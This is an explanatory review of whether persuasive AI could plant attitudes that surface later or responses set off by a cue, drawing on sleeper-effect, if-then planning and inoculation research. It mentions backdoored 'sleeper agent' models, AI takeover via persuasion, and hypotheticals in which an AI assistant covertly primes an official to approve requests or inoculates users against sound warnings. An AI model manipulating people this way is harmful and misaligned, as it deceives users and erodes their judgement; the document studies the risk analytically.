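# Delayed and conditional persuasion effects as a risk from persuasive AI

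## What delayed and conditional persuasion would look like

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. In most research on AI persuasion, a person chats with an AI system for a few minutes and then reports how far they agree with a statement. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, lists the longer-term effects of such conversations among the open questions.

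In delayed and conditional persuasion, a conversation would change someone in a way that shows only later, so an immediate survey would miss it. This could take two forms. A *dormant attitude* is an attitude change that is absent or small right after exposure and appears or grows later without further persuasion. A voter might finish a chat about a candidate unmoved, hear nothing more on the subject, and find two months later that they have come to dislike the candidate. A *triggered response* is an act or judgement that is prepared earlier but occurs only when a particular cue appears. An official might behave normally for weeks after working with an AI assistant, then approve a request without checking it because it contains a certain phrase.

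Whether an AI could cause delayed or conditional persuasion matters for safety testing, because a developer who measures opinions only at the end of the chat would record no effect in either case.

The term "sleeper agents" can cause confusion here because in AI safety it usually refers to AI models, not people. Miyazono, in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, uses it for models that someone has tampered with so that an "activation phrase" sets off malicious behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such triggers backdoors. Whether a trigger works in a model whose training an attacker can corrupt is a separate question from whether one works in a person.

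### Who has raised the worry

Fear of superhuman persuasion extends to the leaders of the AI industry. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence. In October 2026, Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" a great many people, possibly including himself. Tadepalli is much less worried, and finds almost no sign in elections or influence campaigns of the persuasive power that AI systems show in experiments.

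Linch (2026) makes a fuller case in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch argues that AI persuasion is already within the human range and could soon exceed that of the best humans. Linch considers it a key capability in many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover, and argues that it could do catastrophic harm even without one, for instance by entrenching preferences that people would have dropped on better reflection. None of these claims requires the effects of persuasion to be delayed or triggered by a cue. Linch also says that superhuman persuasion does not require "cognitive exploits", meaning inputs that hijack human thinking as a software exploit hijacks a program, and compares it to the persuasion of gifted politicians and founders of religions rather than to "hypnosis machines".

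Writers on security come somewhat closer to describing delayed or conditional persuasion. *Accelerated Cognitive Warfare via the Dual Use of Large Language Models* (2023), a concept paper, describes hidden tactics, used during sessions with a trusted application, that first profile each user and then alter how that user thinks. The think tank RAND has studied AI-induced psychosis as a security threat. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, the greater concern is targeted manipulation, or future AI systems that influence high-risk individuals. These concerns are about covert influence, which could still take effect immediately.

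The claim that an AI could plant an attitude now that surfaces later is hard to find in print. Perhaps the closest example is a reader's comment on *powerful misaligned ais may be extremely persuasive*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The commenter compares extreme persuasion to falling in love against one's better judgement, and predicts that an AI will choose a topic and "3 months later" the person will feel strongly about it and dislike anyone who disagrees. The commenter does not distinguish a dormant attitude, which has to grow after the persuasion has stopped, from one that could build up gradually over three months of daily conversation.

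For triggered responses, the closest argument is in *levels of superpersuasion*, a blog post that ranks degrees of persuasive power from subhuman up to "arbitrary behavioural control". It starts from adversarial examples, the innocent-looking inputs that anyone who knows an AI model's weights can construct to force a specific output. If human brains work similarly, some sequence of words or sounds might force a specific action. The post also gives reasons for doubt: behaviour may be too chaotic to steer, simulating a brain may take impossible amounts of computation, and a conversation may carry too little information for the AI to model a particular brain. The author would be very surprised if such control were possible. Even if it were, a sound that immediately forces a movement would not be a triggered response in the sense used here, which requires preparation and then a delay.

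Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, gives a general reason to doubt such effects. Evolution should have left no easy way for an untrusted party to manipulate a human, because people whom any stranger could manipulate would have fared badly. The argument is weaker for trusted parties, and it offers little reassurance about an assistant that someone consults every day.

### Four curves

An attitude can follow four broad paths after a message. Suppose four groups each receive a different message, and a control group from the same population receives none. Everyone rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 on the day of the message, then again two and eight weeks later. The scores below are invented.

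| Group | Day 0 | Week 2 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group (no message) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Decay | 60 | 53 | 51 |
| Persistence | 60 | 59 | 58 |
| Delayed growth | 50 | 54 | 58 |
| No effect until a cue | 50 | 50 | 50 without the cue, 60 with it |

The effect of a message on any date is the group's score minus the control group's score on that date. *Persistence* is the share of the immediate effect that is still measurable later. In the persistence row, the effect falls from 10 points to 8 by week 8, so persistence is 80%. In the decay row, it is 10%. The two rows differ only in how fast the effect fades, and actual results with AI fall between them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of a chat's effect was still measurable after one month.

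The persistence and delayed-growth groups both score 58 in week 8, so a researcher who measured only then could not tell them apart. The persistence group gained ten points immediately and has since lost two, while the delayed-growth group showed no change on day 0 and gained eight points afterwards. A finding that AI persuasion "lasts for months" therefore describes the persistence row and does not support the idea that an effect can first appear later.

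The *sleeper effect*, the best-known candidate for delayed growth, is a rise over time in the influence of a message that people at first discounted. They discount it because of a *discounting cue*, such as an untrustworthy source or a warning, and may later remember the arguments without the reason for doubting them. Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, separate two versions. In the *absolute* sleeper effect, the discounted message gains influence over time beyond any change in an unexposed group, as in the delayed-growth row. In the *relative* sleeper effect, it may only lose less influence than the same message from a trusted source. For example, if the trusted version falls from 60 to 52 while the discounted one falls from 54 to 53, that is a relative sleeper effect, even though neither version is more persuasive than it was on day 0.

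Kumkale and Albarracín also distinguish a sleeper effect from recovery after a backlash. A message from a disliked source can backfire and lower people's agreement to 45, below the control group's 50. If their agreement later returns to 50, it has risen only because the backlash wore off. Without a control group, that rise would be mistaken for a sleeper effect.

Without the cue, the group in the bottom row of the table matches the control group on every date, so waiting longer will not reveal the effect. To detect it, a researcher has to know or guess the cue and present it.

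### Four tests for the strong version

In its strong version, the risk is that an AI, or someone directing one, could plant a dormant attitude or a triggered response at will and count on it later. Evidence for that has to pass four tests:

1. Someone can produce the effect on purpose.
2. The effect survives the delay.
3. The effect appears when expected.
4. The effect works without the person's knowledge or against the person's goals.

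To produce an effect on purpose, a persuader has to choose the target belief or act beforehand and bring it about more often than chance would. Some people change their minds after any conversation, in all directions, so a story about one of them doesn't prove that a persuader has this ability. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a sceptical review on LessWrong, doubts that a misaligned AI, or a malicious person using one, could reliably manipulate people this way. It also calls for more research on the long-term influence of AI companions.

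Testing whether an effect lasts requires a *follow-up*, a second measurement of the same people days, weeks or months after exposure. Too few studies include one. *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a dataset of repeated conversations between people and AI systems, criticizes research for often treating attitude change as a single end-point rather than a process over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges some evidence of durable influence and calls for more under realistic conditions. The choice of whom to follow up is also biased, because researchers have an obvious reason to measure people again when a message worked on day 0 and much less reason when it seemed to do nothing. A dormant attitude could therefore go undetected.

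Timing is hard to test because a cue may also work on people the AI hasn't prepared. Suppose 20% of officials approve a doubtful request, whether or not the AI has prepared them. Adding a certain phrase raises approval to 25% among officials who never spoke to the AI and to 40% among those it prepared. Among the prepared officials, the phrase alone accounts for 5 of the extra 20 points, and the preparation accounts for the other 15. To separate these effects, a researcher needs four groups: prepared and unprepared people, each with and without the cue. The equivalent test for a dormant attitude is to predict beforehand roughly when it will rise.

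The last test separates the risk from ordinary influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that user. Much of the best evidence on conditional behaviour could fail this test. Psychologists have long studied *implementation intentions*, plans of the form "if situation X arises, then I will do Y". Such a plan ties an act to a later cue, but the person knows about the plan and makes it to serve their own goal.

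Only a single effect that meets all four conditions would establish the strong version, so results from different experiments that each meet some of the conditions can't be combined to establish it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations, but those changes were short-term. Open argument can have effects that last a month. Neither finding shows that a hidden effect lasts a month, and neither involves a cue.

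### How to read the experiments

In this research, a *percentage point* (pp) is one unit on a 0 to 100 opinion scale or, for actions, a difference of one person in every hundred. If the share of officials who do something rises from 20% to 25%, that is an increase of 5 pp but also of 25%, and the two figures are easy to confuse. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation with the model GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 pp more than a fixed message did, which was 41% more.

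Studies that use different scales need a common unit, and the usual choice is the *effect size d*:

d = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If it is 25 points, a 9-point difference between the groups gives d = 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36, and a difference of a little over 16 points gives d = 0.65. When scores in both groups follow a bell curve of equal width, the average treated person scores higher than about 64% of the control group if d = 0.36 and about 74% if d = 0.65, compared with 50% if there is no effect. The 64% figure does not mean that the message persuaded 64% of those who saw it.

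A *control group* shows what would have happened without the treatment. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ, apart from chance, only in the treatment. To detect delayed effects, they also have to measure the control group on every later date. If a scandal breaks in week 5, everyone's opinion of a politician may shift by week 8, and without a control group that shift would look like a delayed effect of the treatment.

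*Preregistration* means filing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before seeing the data. It matters more than usual here because testing for delayed effects on several dates creates more chances for a false positive. A researcher who tracks five attitudes on two later dates makes ten comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive and all are independent, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The researcher could then report only that result and say the effect was due in week 8, without having predicted it.

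*Attrition*, the loss of participants between measurements, can create an apparent sleeper effect even when no one has changed their mind. If half of a group of 100 people score 60 and half score 40, the average is 50. If half of the low scorers are then annoyed enough to ignore the second survey, the average of those who return is just over 53. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, re-contacted participants months after their conversations and checked for this problem. In three of their studies, people who had talked to an AI returned at the same rate as people who had talked to a human. The AI's advantage also held when the researchers reweighted the returning sample and calculated bounds for what the missing people might have answered.

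*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of extreme scores to move back toward the average at the next measurement. Any answer reflects both a fairly stable opinion and passing noise, such as a bad mood or a misread question, and noise has often lowered the scores of people who score unusually low. Suppose a chat has no average effect, but a researcher picks out the participants who scored lowest on day 0 and finds that their scores have risen by week 8. It would look as if a dormant attitude had surfaced. The researcher can check this by also picking the lowest scorers in the control group and seeing whether their scores rise just as much.

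## Theories of how a message or plan could act later

A delayed rise in agreement that survives all these checks still needs an explanation, because a message's influence normally fades. Theories of the sleeper effect attribute the rise to the discounting cue losing its effect. If-then plans and inoculation instead leave something in memory that changes what a person does only when a particular situation arises.

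### Forgetting the source

Carl Hovland and colleagues coined the term "sleeper effect" after studying American army films from the Second World War. On some questions, the films had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. One possible explanation was that soldiers first discounted a film as propaganda, then forgot its source sooner than its content.

Suppose someone reads in a gossip magazine that a common painkiller damages the liver, and dismisses the claim because of where it appeared. Two months later they remember the claim but not the magazine. They no longer have a reason to dismiss it, so they start to believe it.

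People can learn from a source while rejecting it, which a delayed effect of this kind requires. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources. The students answered about 84% of the factual questions correctly when they trusted the source and about 82% when they distrusted it.

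The forgetting account predicts that people whose agreement has grown will be unable to name the source, and that people who can still name it will go on discounting the message. A reminder of the source should bring the doubt back. Whether people learn of the source before or after reading the message shouldn't matter much, since they can forget it either way.

### Dissociation of source and message

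Most of the students could still name the sources a month later, which counted against the prediction about memory. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed *dissociation*, in which people remember both the content and the source but the link between them weakens. The reader in the example could name the magazine if asked, but wouldn't think of it when offered the painkiller. Hovland and two co-authors wrote in 1953 that people may "remember what was said without thinking about who said it".

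On this account, people who can name the source are protected only if something prompts them to think of it. A reminder should still work, as it should if they have forgotten the source. The order of message and cue again makes no difference in principle, because the link between them could weaken whichever comes first.

In 1978 Charles Gruder and colleagues set out the conditions under which dissociation would produce an absolute sleeper effect. The message must be persuasive on its own, and the cue must completely cancel its influence at first. People must then stop associating the cue with the message while the message can still persuade them. Many experiments that found no sleeper effect had not met these conditions, so they were poor tests of the theory. But the conditions also limit what the theory can explain, since few everyday warnings will completely cancel a message's influence.

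Forgetting and dissociation are hard to tell apart. Someone who cannot name a source may have lost the memory or may just be unable to retrieve it, so Kumkale and Albarracín suggest testing recognition as well as recall. Their review found larger sleeper effects where fewer people remembered the cue, which fits both accounts. They also think the original case against forgetting was weaker than it looked, because Hovland and Weiss pooled memory scores across topics, including some with no sleeper effect. The students who remembered the source may therefore not have been the ones whose opinions shifted.

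### Differential decay

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, proposed a simpler process, *differential decay*. They treat the discounting cue as a second message that opposes the first. Each has its own influence, which fades over time. If the two influences are about equal at first and the cue's fades faster, agreement with the first message rises. On this account, the message and cue were never firmly linked in memory, so agreement can rise without them becoming separated.

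The order matters a great deal in this account, and the cue should come after the message. Part of the reasoning comes from a 1959 experiment in which Norman Miller and Donald Campbell presented two opposing messages in close succession. The later message had more influence at first, but the earlier one had more influence after a delay. A warning that comes first also encourages people to argue with the message as they read it. The message then makes less of an impression, and people are more likely to store it together with its source. Pratkanis and colleagues developed their account after finding that sleeper effects appeared fairly reliably only when the cue came last.

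The differential decay account makes a looser prediction about memory for the source, because it distinguishes remembering an event from still being influenced by it. A reader might remember that an editor retracted an article but no longer think worse of its conclusion. Memory for the cue is therefore a poor test of differential decay. In one of the experiments, only 8.4% of participants could correctly recall the discounting note after six weeks, but forgetting alone would explain their change of opinion just as well. Pratkanis and colleagues also accept that dissociation could explain why order matters, if a cue that comes last forms a weaker link with the message.

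Kumkale and Albarracín use general theories of persuasion to offer one possible explanation for why the cue should fade faster than the message, which the ideas above don't explain. Opinions that people reach by thinking through an argument tend to last, while a judgement about the source takes little thought and soon loses its influence. The sleeper effect should therefore be strongest in people who are able and motivated to think about the message.

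Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, question whether people always forget the source of a message faster than its content. They argue that people reporting an opinion later rebuild it from whatever they recall most easily, which depends on what they paid attention to. People who focused on strong arguments from a distrusted source may become more persuaded over time, as in the traditional sleeper effect. People who focused on a trusted source may also become more persuaded, because they may forget how weak its arguments were and remember only that a credible person made the claim. Both effects appeared in the paper's experiments.

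The second kind could matter for AI systems that people regard as experts. A user might reject a claim because the system gave poor reasons for it, then later remember only that a knowledgeable system had made the claim. The experiments used human sources, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation.

### A worked model of differential decay

A simple formula shows how two fading influences can add up to a rising one:

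A(t) = M·exp(−t/a) − C·exp(−t/b)

*A*(*t*) is the effect of the discounted message after *t* weeks, measured in points against a control group. *M* is the initial influence of the message, and *C* is the initial influence of the cue, which acts in the opposite direction. The numbers *a* and *b* set how slowly each influence fades. The message has about 37% of its initial influence left after *a* weeks, and the cue has about 37% left after *b* weeks.

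Suppose that M and C are both 10 points, a is 8 weeks and b is 2 weeks. These values are invented for illustration.

| Weeks after the message | Same message without the cue | Influence of the cue | Discounted message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 7.8 | −3.7 | 4.1 |
| 3.7 | 6.3 | −1.6 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 3.7 | −0.2 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

At first the cue loses influence at 5 points a week (C/b) and the message at only 1.25 (M/a), so agreement rises. Agreement peaks when the two are losing influence equally fast, at t = ln(4) ÷ (1/2 − 1/8), or about 3.7 weeks. After that the message loses influence faster than the cue, and the effect fades.

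The growth depends heavily on the strength of the cue. If C is 5 instead of 10, the effect starts at 5 points and peaks at just under 6, a rise that would be easy to miss. If C is 2.5, the effect does not rise. If C is 15, the message backfires at first, and part of the later rise is only recovery from that initial backfire.

In this model, a message with a discounting cue never has more influence than the same message without one. The cue always subtracts from the message's influence, although the amount it subtracts can shrink over time. The averages in Kumkale and Albarracín's review fit this pattern. Discounted messages were at first much less persuasive than messages with no cue, and by the later measurement they were about as persuasive, but not more so.

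A persuader who wants the largest possible effect therefore has no reason to add a discounting cue, but one who wants to avoid detection might have a reason to. In the example, a survey on the first day would show no effect, yet by week 8 the discounted message has an effect of 3.5 points, compared with 3.7 without the cue. Choosing a cue that cancels the message almost exactly is difficult because the persuader must know beforehand how strongly each will affect the audience.

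The result depends on the cue leaving M and a unchanged. Kumkale and Albarracín mention that this could fail because good arguments from a bad source may puzzle people into thinking harder about the arguments. The cue could then make the message's impression stronger or more lasting, and the message might eventually become more persuasive than the version without the cue.

### How an if-then plan is thought to work

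People often fail to do what they intend. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) reports that in studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of people who meant to act didn't. Some forget, some miss the opportunity to act, and some are busy with other goals when it arises.

An if-then plan is meant to close this gap. "I intend to exercise" states only a goal, while "If I wake up tomorrow and it's a workday, then I will jog for 20 minutes" also specifies the situation and the act. A person who makes such a plan deliberately links the situation and the act in memory, which should help in two ways.

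Planning to act in a particular situation makes that situation easier to notice. It can catch the person's attention even while they are busy with something else. In one experiment, people who had planned to collect a coupon from a particular room were quicker to recognise words related to the route there.

When the cue appears, the act starts quickly and with little deliberation, because the person made the decision when they made the plan. Prestwich and colleagues describe this as handing control of the act to the cue, and compare it with practised skills such as driving, in which people react to traffic while holding a conversation. Some experiments suggest that a planned response can begin even when the person hasn't consciously seen the cue.

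That sounds close to a triggered response that someone else could install, but in the theory a plan is only a means to a goal. The theory separates choosing a goal from acting on it, and plans belong to the second stage. A plan helps people do what they already want to do and is not supposed to make them want something new. The evidence mostly supports this. Making a plan barely changes how strongly people hold the goal, and several studies found that plans had more effect on people whose goals were strong, though others did not. Plans also seem to be less effective against strong habits.

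Training people to associate a cue with an act might work without the goal. In one experiment that Prestwich and colleagues describe, such training initially worked about as well as a plan. But when the researchers gave participants the same goal again a week later, those who had made a plan did better than those who had only learned the association. The researchers suspected that planning creates a richer memory than repetition does.

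A person doesn't have to be aware of a goal for it to trigger a plan. In another experiment, people planned to solve puzzles quickly, and researchers then used words such as "fast" in a separate task to activate the goal of speed without their noticing. The plan took effect only when the goal was active. A persuader might therefore be able to influence when a plan takes effect, but the participants in this experiment had made the plan themselves.

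In the earlier example, an official approves a request without checking it because it contains a certain phrase. An AI assistant could propose a plan for this: "If a request mentions an earlier approval, then I will sign it straight away." An official with a large backlog might adopt the plan to save time, and might follow it with little thought. But if the phrase is really a way to get dangerous requests approved, the official has been deceived about the plan's purpose. The theory explains why the official could respond to the phrase so readily, but it gives no reason to expect the official to keep to the plan after learning its purpose.

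### Inoculation as a conditional effect

William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s, after some American prisoners of the Korean War chose to stay with their captors and many people suspected brainwashing. He proposed helping people resist persuasion in the way a vaccine helps them resist disease, by showing them a weakened version of an opposing argument, together with its refutation, before they met the full version.

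According to the theory, this should work for two reasons. The warning makes people realise that a belief they took for granted could be attacked, and this sense of *threat* motivates them to defend it. The refutation then gives them material for the defence and practice in using it.

The effect of an inoculation message is conditional because it may not show until someone attacks the belief it protects. Suppose two groups both rate their support for vaccination at 80 out of 100, and only one receives an inoculation message. Both groups still score 80 when surveyed a week later. They then read an article attacking vaccines, and support falls to 77 in the group that received the message and to 70 in the other.

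Real inoculation messages are sometimes more visible, because they can also persuade people directly. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested a text on the scientific consensus about climate change. Readers' estimates of the consensus rose, even though they later saw misinformation about it.

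The mechanism does not require the refuted argument to be false. An AI system could tell a user that critics will call its advice unsafe, refute a weak version of their argument, and so prepare the user to dismiss a sound warning later.

Inoculation theorists traditionally expected resistance to grow for some days after the message, as people thought of more arguments. That would make resistance a delayed effect as well as a conditional one. But Maertens and colleagues found that protection faded fastest soon after the message and more slowly later, like ordinary forgetting.

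They explain this through memory. People can use a refutation only while they remember it, so protection should last as long as the memory does, and repeating the content should restore that protection. Motivation still matters, mainly because motivated people learn the content better. In one experiment, a video that repeated the lesson strengthened people's memory of it, while one that repeated only the warning had little effect. This supports the memory account but is weaker evidence against motivation as an explanation, because the warning video didn't noticeably increase people's motivation.

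### Which of the four tests each theory allows

The theories allow different parts of the strong version of the risk.

| Theory | Produced on purpose | Survives the delay | Appears when expected | Without the person's knowledge or against their goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper effect | Yes, if the cue nearly cancels a strong message | Yes, if the message outlasts the cue | Only roughly | Partly: the person may not notice the later change |
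| If-then plan | Yes, if the person agrees to make the plan | Yes, while the goal and the plan last | Yes, when the situation arises | No, although the person may not notice the cue |
| Inoculation | Yes | Yes, while the person remembers the content | Yes, when the opposing argument arrives | Partly: the persuader can hide the purpose |

The main weakness of the sleeper effect as a tool is that its timing is hard to predict. The worked model gives a peak at 3.7 weeks only because it assumes particular rates of fading, which none of the theories supplies. Albarracín and colleagues argue that the effect depends on what happens to people's memories, not on the passage of time as such. Researchers have reported sleeper effects after 45 minutes and after six weeks.

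If-then plans and inoculation give the persuader much more control over timing, because the persuader can name the cue or even supply it. But they depend more on what the person already wants or believes.

None of these theories predicts that a person will do something they would reject on reflection. The sleeper effect comes closest, since the reader of the gossip magazine ends up believing something they would doubt if they thought of the source. But this is a change of opinion, which may not affect what they do, and all three accounts attribute it to a lapse in memory or a fading impression. None of them implies that the reader would keep the belief, let alone act on it, after looking up its source.

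## Laboratory tests of persuasion that grows with time

In the 1949 study that introduced the sleeper effect, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield compared soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not. Kumkale and Albarracín report that the gap between the two groups was wider after nine weeks than after five days, and that the viewers' agreement with the film had risen. The study had a control group on both dates, which makes it a better test than many later ones.

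Only some of the opinions showed this rise, though. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, objected that Hovland and his co-authors had set no rule beforehand for which opinions should grow, so a few could have risen by chance. Hovland's study also had no version of the film from a more trusted source, so it could not show whether distrust had held opinions down at first.

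Hovland and Weiss dealt with the second problem in 1951 by attributing identical articles to trusted or distrusted sources. In their paper's opening summary, they claimed that scepticism faded with time and readers came to accept the "untrustworthy" material. The data from this and similar experiments of the period support a weaker claim, that articles from trusted sources lost influence while those from distrusted sources held steady or gained slightly.

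Gillig and Greenwald reviewed the field in 1974 and found no experiment since the film study with a statistically significant rise in persuasion among people who had heard from a distrusted source. The significant result was usually only a relative sleeper effect, in which the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed, mainly because the trusted ones lost influence.

### Seven failures

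Gillig and Greenwald originally wanted to use the sleeper effect to study how long people go on rejecting a message. About three quarters of the recent textbooks on their shelves described the effect as established. But they couldn't produce it, and trying to do so gradually became the main aim of their project.

Their seven experiments involved a total of 656 people and used videotaped messages against penicillin, against routine medical check-ups and in favour of huge daily doses of vitamin C. In the early experiments, the distrusted source was a "nature therapist" hostile to modern medicine. In later ones, the researchers instead told viewers that the content was not necessarily factual. Participants gave their opinions on 15-point scales soon after the message and again 10 to 14 days later.

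Agreement with the discounted messages barely changed. Together the experiments had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point, so they would probably have detected a sizeable effect under these conditions. In the three experiments that also used a trusted source, agreement with that source fell significantly, but only among people who had not received counterarguments beforehand. The familiar narrowing of the gap between the two sources may therefore depend on audiences knowing too little about the topic to dispute the message.

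The vitamin C experiment shows how easily a rise in agreement can be mistaken for a sleeper effect. The message backfired at first, and although agreement rose over the two weeks, it was still lower at the end than among people who had never received the message.

### A disclaimer that comes last

These failures did not rule out the sleeper effect, because it can appear only if a strong message outlasts a cue that at first cancels its effect. *Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect* (Gruder et al., 1978) describes two experiments designed to meet those conditions. According to Pratkanis and colleagues, participants read a 1,000-word magazine article against the four-day work week and underlined its main arguments. In a note, the editor then told them that new research had shown the conclusion to be false. They rated the article's trustworthiness before giving their own opinion.

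In the version with the strongest cue, the article also included overbearing phrases, such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", to provoke resistance. Gruder and colleagues found an absolute sleeper effect only when their conditions were met, but a second message, against a law that let drivers turn right at a red light, did not produce the effect.

Pratkanis and colleagues then ran 17 experiments to find out which parts of this procedure mattered. In the first 16, a total of 478 participants saw many short messages on a computer in sessions of about an hour. Some messages praised invented products and were attributed to either the manufacturer or the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Others argued about public policy on a simulated talk show. "Delay" meant the number of other screens, at most 20, between a message and the question about it.

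These experiments contained 26 tests of the sleeper effect. Five were significant, four of them when the cue came after the message. If there were no effect, chance should produce fewer than one significant rise in 26 tests, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the five results. But they seem to include one borderline result and one in which agreement rose and then fell.

The individual results were also hard to repeat. A clear sleeper effect in the seventh experiment all but vanished in a near-exact repetition, and two others also failed to recur. Most of the tests had only about a 40% to 60% chance of detecting a small effect, so some of these failures could themselves be bad luck. Averaged across the computer experiments, the effect was 0.065 when the cue came last and −0.016 when it came before or with the message. (Pratkanis and colleagues call this figure *d*, but they calculated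 it from the slope of opinion over time, so it isn't directly comparable with the *d* for a difference between two groups.)

After participants rated each source's trustworthiness, they initially discounted messages from trusted sources too, and their agreement with those messages then tended to recover. Pratkanis and colleagues suspect that the rating task made people wary of persuasion in general. If so, part of the sleeper effect in these experiments may come from the rating task rather than the untrustworthy source.

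The last experiment is the most convincing because it covered a realistic delay. Pratkanis and colleagues repeated the four-day-week study with 400 students and reached 294 of them by telephone six weeks later, supposedly for an unrelated survey. Those who dropped out had held similar opinions to those who stayed.

| What students read | Right after reading | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
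| Article, then editor's note | Close to students who read no article | Significant rise |
| Shortened article, then editor's note | Close to students who read no article | Smaller rise, not conclusive |
| Editor's note, then article | Moderately persuaded | Slight fall, not significant |
| Article without the note | Most persuaded | Significant fall |

The significant rise was larger than any change among students who had read an unrelated article, so it was an absolute sleeper effect. It came from 54 people and one topic. The result also fit the theory slightly poorly. By week six, students who read the article without the note had lost so much of their agreement that, by a test Gruder and colleagues had proposed, too little of the article's influence remained to produce a sleeper effect. Pratkanis and colleagues attribute this to imprecision in that group's average. They describe the sleeper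 effect across their experiments as real but "clearly weak".

A cue that comes after the message can also fail to make people doubt it in the first place. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) gave 435 people a fictitious news report about the shutdown of a waterworks, including a claim about the cause and a later retraction. The claim and the retraction each came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. The source affected how much readers continued to believe the original claim only if they learned who it was before reading a statement, rather than afterwards.

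A sleeper effect is therefore hard to produce deliberately. A discounting cue that comes before the message undermines the later growth in persuasion, and a weak cue that comes after it may not suppress the message at all. Gruder avoided both problems with an editor's note that bluntly contradicted the article, followed immediately by questions about its credibility. Few everyday messages are followed by a cue this strong.

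### Steering attention to the argument or the source

Albarracín and colleagues produced sleeper effects by directing people's attention. In their first two experiments, students read two advertisements for a fictional student party, one giving its proposals and the other describing its candidates. Some read strong proposals, such as financial support for students with good results, from unimpressive candidates. Others read weak proposals, such as spending unused tuition fees on student government banquets, from experienced candidates.

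The researchers then directed students' attention to either the proposals or the candidates. In the first experiment, they asked 12 questions about the assigned topic and had students recall what they had read about it. In the second, students read one advertisement twice, underlined its key words and noted what stood out. Everyone rated the idea of voting for the party from −5 to +5, once soon after reading and again about 45 minutes later.

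| What students read | Focus of attention | Change, first experiment (215 students) | Change, second experiment (74 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong proposals, weak candidates | Proposals | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Strong proposals, weak candidates | Candidates | −0.53 | +0.04 |
| Weak proposals, strong candidates | Candidates | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Weak proposals, strong candidates | Proposals | −0.26 | −0.46 |

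Support grew when students had focused on the more impressive part of what they read. In the first experiment, the effect of this focus was *d* = 0.86 for students who had read strong proposals and 0.52 for those who had read weak ones. The same pattern appeared in a third experiment, which used another topic and a two-week delay.

In the first experiment, participants answered the questions after the initial rating. Spending several minutes considering whether a party's proposals are useful could have persuaded them further, in which case the later rise would not reflect a dormant attitude. The second experiment avoids this problem by directing attention before the first rating, but it was small, and its result for strong proposals fell just short of significance (*p* < 0.08).

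Neither experiment included students who saw no advertisements, so the researchers compared initial ratings with the midpoint of the scale. That is reasonable for a party nobody had heard of, but it leaves some doubt about whether persuasion grew. In the first experiment, the average rating among students who focused on the strong candidates rose from −0.37 to 0.03, from negative to almost exactly neutral. The traditional effect looks more like real growth, because the average among students who focused on strong proposals rose from 0.17 to 0.73.

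Students' memory of the advertisements fits the explanation. In the second experiment, students who had focused on the proposals later recalled an average of 2.7 of the four, compared with 1.8 for those who had focused on the candidates. But the researchers measured memory after the final rating, so students may have changed their minds first and then recalled whatever supported the change. The data fit both explanations about equally well.

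### Headlines that begin with "Shocking!"

The most recent experiments to report a delayed rise used headlines that open with words such as "Shocking!", which millions of people see every day. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters*, proposed that these words act as discounting cues because readers associate them with poor journalism.

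*Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) reports five studies, all with Chinese participants. In the first, 503 people rated how much they believed headlines such as "Shocking! Smoking may bring lower back pain" or the same headlines without the opening word. People believed the sensational versions less at first, but their belief in them had risen 54 days later. A second study found the same pattern with other health headlines after two weeks. The remaining studies added full articles, reminders of the original headline, and statements on related topics. Across all five, the initial drop in belief and the later rise were both medium-sized.

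Petrova does not report that belief in the sensational headlines ever overtook belief in the plain ones. If it had, opening with "Shocking!" would make a claim more convincing in the long run. In the two-week study, for example, sensational wording lowered belief at first, but this effect disappeared and belief rebounded, which is consistent with a penalty wearing off. Petrova's title, which says such headlines "eventually build belief", therefore goes further than the results. The researchers leave open whether the sensational word makes a claim more memorable or the doubt simply fades.

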